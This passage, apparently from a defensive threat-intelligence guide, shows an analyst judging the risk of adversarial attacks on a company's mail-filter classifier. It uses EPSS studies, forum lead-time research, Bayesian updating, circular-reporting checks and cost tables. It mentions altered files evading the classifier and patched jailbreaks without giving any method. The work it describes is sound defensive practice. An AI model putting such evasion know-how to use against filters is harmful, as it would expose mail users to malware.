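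The company can avoid most of this delay by deciding in advance which actions need confirmation. Searching old mail for a reported file hash does no harm if the report is false, so the pipeline can do it at once. Blocking every PDF or retraining the filter could stop legitimate mail, so a person should first read the original source. If 20 of the 585 flagged posts would lead to such a step and each takes half an hour to check, the review takes ten hours. Vasan and colleagues suggest that the software attach supporting evidence to each claim, so the reviewer doesn't have to reread the whole report.

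When the company retrains the classifier, it can limit how many new examples come from any one source and keep a fixed set of carefully checked posts out of the training data. If the retrained classifier does worse on those posts, the engineers can return to the previous version while they look for the cause. Some of the posts should be recent, to test whether the classifier still recognises the way people write about new attacks.

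## Turning the sources into a threat assessment

The mail company's analyst may by now have a preprint, a library's release notes and a forum advertisement, all graded and checked. Her manager wants to know how likely an attack on the filter is this quarter and whether it is worth paying to prevent one. Nobody appears to have compared forecasts of attacks on AI systems with what later happened. Researchers have been able to do this for ordinary software flaws because sensor networks record which flaws attackers try to exploit.

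### Predicting which software flaws attackers will use

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates daily how likely it is that somebody will try to exploit each published CVE in the next 30 days. FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, publishes the scores. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version. Sensor records from four organisations showed attempts to exploit 12,243 of 192,035 CVEs (6.4%) between July 2016 and December 2022. A machine-learning model combined 1,477 facts about each CVE, such as its age, the vendor and whether exploit code was public.

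The researchers trained the model on data up to October 2022, scored every flaw as of 1 December, and compared the scores with the exploitation attempts recorded over the next 30 days. They then examined how a company would have fared using various rules to decide which flaws to fix. They call precision *efficiency*, here the share of the fixed flaws that attackers tried to exploit, and recall *coverage*, the share of the exploited flaws that the company would have fixed.

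| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Efficiency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity score (CVSS) of 9.7 or more | 13.7% | 6.5% | 32.3% |
| Listed in KEV, the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws | 0.5% | 53.2% | 5.9% |
| Exploit included in Metasploit, a public attack toolkit | 1.0% | 60.5% | 14.9% |
| EPSS of 0.36 or more | 3.5% | 78.5% | 67.8% |

The existence of a packaged exploit was a much better guide to which vulnerabilities attackers would use than severity, which was a poor one. A packaged exploit is the closest counterpart to a new module in an attack library.

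Jacobs and colleagues also checked whether the probabilities were realistic, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). EPSS scored 0.0162, where 0 is perfect, but low scores are easy to get for rare events. Attackers tried to exploit about 4% of flaws that month, so giving every flaw a 4% chance would have scored about 0.04.

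EPSS did much worse at giving early warning. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) checked all 1,226 flaws then in KEV and found that only 19.9% had reached a score of 0.5 before they entered the catalogue, while 22.4% had no score at all. The study used one score per month, so it could have missed higher scores that lasted only a few days. More importantly, the two tests measured different things. Attackers tried to exploit nearly 8,000 flaws in December 2022 alone, so they had probably been using most of them for some time. Predicting that an attack will continue is easier than predicting that a new one will begin, and the mail company needs to know about new ones.

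Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, tested early warning more directly. They assumed that a company could examine only 5% of new flaws and selected that 5% using the scores available 30 days after publication. Of 38,368 flaws from 2025, 40 entered KEV in the following 180 days. EPSS caught 16 of these and CVSS caught 5, while a random choice would have caught about 2. Many flaws had the same CVSS score, so the CVSS result depended partly on how the researchers broke ties, but it could not have exceeded 9. For early 2026, only 11 flaws entered KEV. CVSS caught 4 and EPSS caught 3, too few to say which was better.

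Martinuz and Ceravolo left out another 92 flaws from 2025 because KEV already listed them by day 30, the decision day. A company that waited a month for better information would therefore have been too late for 92 of the 132 listings, or 70%. The true share may be higher, because exploitation can begin well before a flaw enters the catalogue.

The records also have gaps. NIST's *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025) warns that some EPSS values are known to be inaccurate and that lists such as KEV may be incomplete. *FORGE* (2026) criticises EPSS for counting exploit code without checking that it works. On 5 October 2026, Empirical Security, the company that trains the EPSS model, counted at least 1,983 CVE numbers in public use that had no record in the official list.

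EPSS needs regular replacement too. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports that version 3 had slowly lost a little accuracy over two years. Version 5 came out in June 2026. By the maker's own figures, in Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, it scored 0.633, up from 0.514 for version 4, on a scale where guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1.

### How early forums mention a threat

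Paladini, Ferro and colleagues (2024), in *You Might Have Known It Earlier*, measured whether criminal forums mention threats before security reports do. They compared 88 million posts from 34 forums with about 75,000 reports and news articles, both covering January 2002 to April 2023. Language software selected the relevant posts and extracted the names of malware, tools and attackers. For each name $w$ that appeared in both collections, the researchers calculated the lead time from the dates of first mention:

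$$l(w)=t_{\text{report}}(w)-t_{\text{forum}}(w)$$

About 65% of the names appeared on the forums before they appeared in the reports. Forum members discussed Agent Tesla, a program for controlling other people's computers, for three years before the reports mentioned it. On average, the forums were ahead for names that first appeared there up to 2015, but the reports were ahead for those that first appeared there after 2017. Paladini and colleagues suggest that criminals may have moved to other channels, such as Telegram, or that security companies now watch more closely.

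Part of this decline probably comes from the method, and the study doesn't show how much. The data end in April 2023, so a name first posted in 2022 can lead the reports by at most 16 months but can trail them by up to 20 years. For a name first posted in 2003, the limits are roughly reversed. The average would therefore have fallen even if forum dates and report dates were unrelated.

The 65% also covers only names that appeared in both collections. It leaves out everything forum members discussed that no report ever mentioned, so it is not a success rate for predictions. An analyst reading the forums at the time would have had to pick the important names from more than 55,000. Many lead times were also too long to be useful. Until 2012 the typical lead time was between four and nine years, and no company would keep a defence ready for that long because of one forum post.

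The extraction also introduced errors, with a precision of 82% and a recall of 85% on test sentences from the forums. Paladini and colleagues used only English-language forums and could not check whether posts were true.

### Why these results carry over only in part

EPSS can score flaws in the software around a model, such as the library that opens attachments before the mail filter examines them. It can't score the attack in the preprint, because that attack has no CVE number. An equivalent system for such attacks would be hard to build, because EPSS was trained on thousands of exploited flaws and there is no comparable record of attacks on models. Foundjem and colleagues assembled a list of threats, but it doesn't show how often attackers have used them.

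The sensors wouldn't help much, because they detect known attacks by signature and an altered file is meant to look harmless. Every copy of a faulty program also has the same flaw until someone updates it, but an attack on one model often fails on another.

Some lessons still apply. The analyst should give more weight to working public code than to how alarming an attack sounds. She should expect much of the warning to come late, and she should record her forecasts so she can check them.

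### Updating an estimate after an advertisement

Suppose the analyst sees a forum advertisement for a service that gets files past mail filters. She wants to estimate the chance of a campaign this quarter against classifiers like the company's. All the numbers in this example are invented:

- A campaign takes place in 2% of quarters.
- The analyst sees an advertisement before 40% of campaigns.
- She also sees one in 10% of quiet quarters, because sellers exaggerate and some products never work.

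In 1,000 such quarters, 20 would have a campaign, and she would see an advertisement in 8 of them. She would also see one in 98 of the 980 quiet quarters. That makes 106 quarters with an advertisement, of which 8 have a campaign. The same calculation is known as Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{0.40\times0.02}{0.40\times0.02+0.10\times0.98}=\frac{0.008}{0.106}\approx 7.5\%$$

If she sees no advertisement, she uses the chances of not seeing one, 60% before a campaign and 90% in a quiet quarter:

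$$\frac{0.60\times0.02}{0.60\times0.02+0.90\times0.98}=\frac{0.012}{0.894}\approx 1.3\%$$

The advertisement almost quadruples the estimated probability of a campaign, but it remains low. Finding no advertisement changes the estimate much less, because most campaigns in this example start without one.

The 10% is the easiest of the three numbers to estimate, since the analyst can count how many past quarters had an advertisement. The estimate also depends heavily on it, rising only to 3.9% if she saw an advertisement in 20% of quiet quarters, but to 14% if she saw one in 5%. The 40% is harder to estimate because she would need a list of known campaigns. The 2% is largely a judgement. Even if the company had seen no campaign in 12 quarters, the true rate could be as high as 22%, since at that rate 12 quiet quarters in a row would happen about 5% of the time.

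### When a second report adds nothing

A week later, a security newsletter also describes the service. The odds of a campaign started at 2 to 98. An advertisement is four times as likely before a campaign as in a quiet quarter, so it raised the odds to 8 to 98, which is the 7.5% from before. If the analyst treats the newsletter as new evidence of the same strength, she will multiply by four again and get 32 to 98, or about 25%.

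That is correct only if the newsletter's author learned about the service independently. If the author copied the advertisement, the newsletter is circular reporting, and the estimate should stay at 7.5%. The author would have copied the advertisement whether or not a campaign was coming, so the article is equally likely in both cases and the odds don't change.

The error grows quickly. If the analyst counted four copies of one advertisement as independent, her estimate would reach 84%.

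Some reports are partly independent. A different seller might offer a similar service because he has seen demand for it or read the same preprint. Suppose a second seller follows the first in 45% of quarters with a campaign and 30% of quiet ones. The second offer then raises the odds of a campaign by half, from 8:98 to 12:98, which is a probability of about 11%.

To find out whether a report is a copy, the analyst looks for its earliest source and asks what the later author could have seen that the first did not. A customer's own test or a sample of an altered file would be new evidence. Shared mistakes are a useful clue to copying, since two people rarely misspell a product's name or get a price wrong in the same way by chance. EPSS uses a simple version of this check by counting original Twitter posts about a flaw and ignoring retweets, though Jacobs and colleagues did not try to remove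 posts by bots.

### From a probability to a decision

To decide what to do, the manager needs to know how exposed the company is and what an attack would cost, as well as the 7.5% estimate.

The advertisement may not help the analyst estimate exposure. SC Media UK reports that forum sellers often give only a victim's industry or approximate revenue, not its name. The analyst assumes a 50% chance that a campaign would include her company's customers. For the next step, she uses the engineers' own test, in which 6% of altered files passed the complete filter. At that rate, an attacker who sends 50 such files has about a 95% chance of getting at least one delivered ($1-0.94^{50}$).

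She therefore assumes a 30% chance that a campaign aimed at the company would lead to a serious infection, which would cost $400,000. If a campaign takes place, the expected loss is $0.5\times0.3\times\$400{,}000=\$60{,}000$.

The company can choose between two measures for the quarter. Rescanning delivered attachments with newer signatures costs $2,000 and would halve the loss, because staff would find infections sooner. Adding a second classifier costs $6,000, including the time spent on harmless invoices it would block, and would prevent 80% of the loss. The table shows each measure's expected saving minus its cost.

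| Estimated chance of a campaign | Scan again | Add a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3% (no advertisement) | −$1,600 | −$5,400 |
| 2% (before looking) | −$1,400 | −$5,000 |
| 7.5% (one advertisement) | +$300 | −$2,400 |
| 25% (a copy counted as independent) | +$5,400 | +$5,800 |

The advertisement barely justifies scanning again. If the analyst had counted the newsletter as an independent source, the company would have chosen the more expensive measure. Because the margin at 7.5% is so small, the analyst should tell the manager that a slightly different assumption would reverse the result. The manager may still choose to scan again because scanning is cheap and easy to stop.

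A company that doesn't trust such numbers can sort threats into categories instead. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision method for software flaws that uses no probabilities. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) lists SSVC's common factors as whether anyone has exploited the flaw, how much control it gives an attacker, whether attackers can reach the system, and how much the organisation depends on it. For the preprint's attack, the answers might be "demonstrated only", "partial", "open to any sender" and "high".

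The last answer can decide the outcome. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* applied SSVC to 600 Microsoft flaws, 13 of which were in KEV. All 13 landed in the top category with an assumed high impact on the organisation, 8 with a medium impact and none with a low one. Someone who knows the business should therefore supply this answer. The study recommends interpreting scores in the organisation's own context and advises against averaging those from different systems, because they measure different things.

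### Keeping the record

The analyst needs a record of these judgements, or she will have to start again each time somebody mentions the attack. One entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Altered program files get past malware classifiers of our type |
| Source | University preprint; a vendor's blog and two newsletters copy it |
| Date | Published 28 August 2026, entered 2 September |
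| Grade | B2 |
| Access needed | Can send mail and train a substitute model; sees only bounces |
| Affected systems | Attachment filter, model version 14 |
| Test result | 12 of 200 altered files passed the complete filter on 22 September |
| Decision | Scan delivered attachments again until the end of December |
| Owner | The engineer responsible for the filter |
| Expiry date | 31 December 2026 |

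On the expiry date, the owner has to renew, change or retire the entry. Without an expiry date, old warnings stay on the list because nobody wants to be responsible for removing them.

Entries go out of date at different speeds. The company could check jailbreaks every month, forum advertisements every quarter and research results every six months. It needs to check an attack library whenever a new version appears.

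Some changes call for a new test straight away:

- Engineers retrain the model or change the score at which it blocks a file.
- The provider of a hosted model replaces it, perhaps under the same name.
- Senders start to see more than a bounce, such as a reason for the rejection.
- The e-mail assistant gets permission to do something new, such as send replies.

If engineers deploy version 15 of the filter, the entry should read "not tested on version 15" until they have repeated the test.

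When a tool disappears or a jailbreak stops working, the entry's owner archives it and notes the reason. A patched jailbreak is still useful as a test, because a later version of the model may be vulnerable to it again. After a seller closes, the method may still work, and other sellers may reuse the name, as they did with WormGPT. If the attack still works, its entry stays active after the owner archives the product's entry.

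The record should also include alternative names. Cisco Talos notes that written threat reports are hard to index and that companies name attackers inconsistently. Paladini and colleagues needed a dictionary of aliases for their software to recognise WannaCry and WCry as the same malware. Without a list of aliases, the analyst may count the same threat twice or overlook the earlier entry.

She should keep old estimates when she adds new ones. One flaw that Martinuz and Ceravolo describe had an EPSS score of 0.035 a week after publication and 0.638 after 30 days. It entered KEV 52 days later. Anyone who saw only the later score would think the danger had been obvious from the start.

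### Wording the judgement

Words such as "possible" and "unlikely" mean very different things to different people, so US intelligence agencies use a fixed scale, on which "very unlikely" means 5% to 20% and "unlikely" means 20% to 45%. The chance of a campaign in the example, 7.5%, is "very unlikely" on this scale. The analyst should give the number as well, because a manager who read only the words might do nothing, even though scanning again is worth its cost.

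She should also keep probability separate from confidence, which describes how good the evidence is. She can have high confidence in an estimate of 7.5% if it is based on years of sensor data, but only low confidence in the same estimate if it is based on one advertisement and several guesses. Under the US standard, analysts should not put both in the same sentence, because readers confuse "low confidence" with "low probability".

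A useful judgement for the manager might read:

> We estimate a 7 or 8% chance of a campaign against filters like ours by the end of December, up from 2%. Our confidence is low because the estimate rests on one advertisement for a product that nobody has tested. Our supplier reads English and Russian forums but not private channels. We would raise the estimate if we obtained a working sample or saw repeated attempts in our logs.

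A useful threat assessment gives a period and an event that the company can check afterwards. It also identifies where nobody looked. Without this, a manager could take "We found no other evidence" to mean that the analyst had searched everywhere. "Attackers may target AI filters in the near future" would be of little use, since no outcome could prove it wrong.

### Measuring whether the work pays

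The best measure of threat assessments is how many decisions they change. Before delivering one, the analyst can ask the manager what she would do without it. If she had planned to buy a second classifier and now chooses a cheaper scan, the assessment saved money even though no attack took place. An assessment that confirms her plan may still reassure her, but the company shouldn't spend much on assessments like that.

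Lead time is the interval between the analyst's warning and the date on which the company would have learned of the attack anyway. If she enters the preprint on 2 September and the filter's supplier sends an alert on 14 October, the lead is 42 days. The engineers finish their test on 22 September, so the company has 22 days to act on the result before the alert arrives. She should include the cases where the supplier was first, or the average lead will be too high. She should also wait before counting recent warnings, because only short leads can have appeared so far. Paladini and colleagues had the same problem with names from 2022.

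False alarms take up working hours. If 30 warnings in a year lead to six tests and two changes to the filter, the company can work out the time spent per change and decide whether that is reasonable. It should also count misses by having the analyst check, after each real attack on the company or a similar company, whether the record had an entry for it.

She can't judge the 2% estimate by waiting for campaigns, because at that rate she would expect one in about 12 years. She can instead forecast more frequent events, such as whether a jailbreak will still work next month or whether a library will add a certain attack within six months. After 50 such forecasts, she can calculate a Brier score and compare it with the score she would have got by always forecasting the average rate.

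The company can also measure a source's value by comparing results with and without it, as Bossi and colleagues did for DarkBot by running matching forum threads. It could give two engineers the same ten threats and let only one of them see the forum reports it buys. If both make the same decisions, the company could probably cancel the subscription.

### What small and large teams can sustain

The mail company has one analyst, who can spend four hours a week on this work, or 52 hours a quarter. If she keeps 30 entries and reviews each for half an hour, the reviews take 15 hours. Three tests of eight hours each take another 24. She has 13 hours left, or one hour a week, to read everything new.

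| Task | One analyst, four hours a week | A team of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Reads release notes, supplier alerts and a few researchers' new papers; buys forum reports | Runs an automated pipeline and checks what it selects |
| Keeping records | About 30 entries | Hundreds, with owners in several departments |
| Testing | Three attacks a quarter | A standard set of attacks on every new model version |
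| Forecasting | A few estimates, given as ranges | Enough forecasts to measure how accurate they are |
| Most likely failure | Misses a threat, or leaves and takes her knowledge with her | Collects more than the company can act on |

A small team should therefore choose efficiency over coverage, as Jacobs and colleagues suggest for organisations with few resources. More warnings don't help a company that can't respond to them. Jacobs and colleagues cite research on hundreds of companies, which found that the typical company fixed 15.5% of its open software flaws in a month and a quarter of companies fixed less than 6.6%.

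Groups in which companies share information about attacks can provide what a small team lacks. EPSS came from such a group. More than 170 practitioners, researchers and officials from around the world advised on its design, and security companies supplied private sensor data to train the model. Anyone can now use the scores without access to that data.

Ten mail companies could do something similar on a small scale. If a campaign reaches all ten, and each has a 10% chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one does is 65% ($1-0.9^{10}$). They could also better estimate how rare campaigns are. One company's 12 quiet quarters are compatible with a rate of up to 22%, but ten companies with 12 quiet quarters each would lower that limit to about 2.5%. This assumes that the companies would recognise a campaign and that their experiences are independent. But one campaign may hit several companies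 at once, so the true limit would be higher.

A group can also create circular reporting. If one member reports an attack and three others pass the report on, a fifth may think that four companies have seen it. The group can prevent most of this confusion by numbering each original observation and requiring members to quote the number when they forward a report. Members who buy forum reports from the same supplier should say so, because their warnings may come from a single post.

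Members also need rules on what to share. After removing customers' details, the mail company can share the number of attempts, the dates, samples of altered files and which part of the filter stopped them. It should keep the filter's settings to itself. Many groups use FIRST's Traffic Light Protocol, whose labels range from red, for the named recipients only, to clear, for anyone. The analyst can check a report's label to see whether she may forward it to the filter's supplier, who may be the only one able to fix the model.
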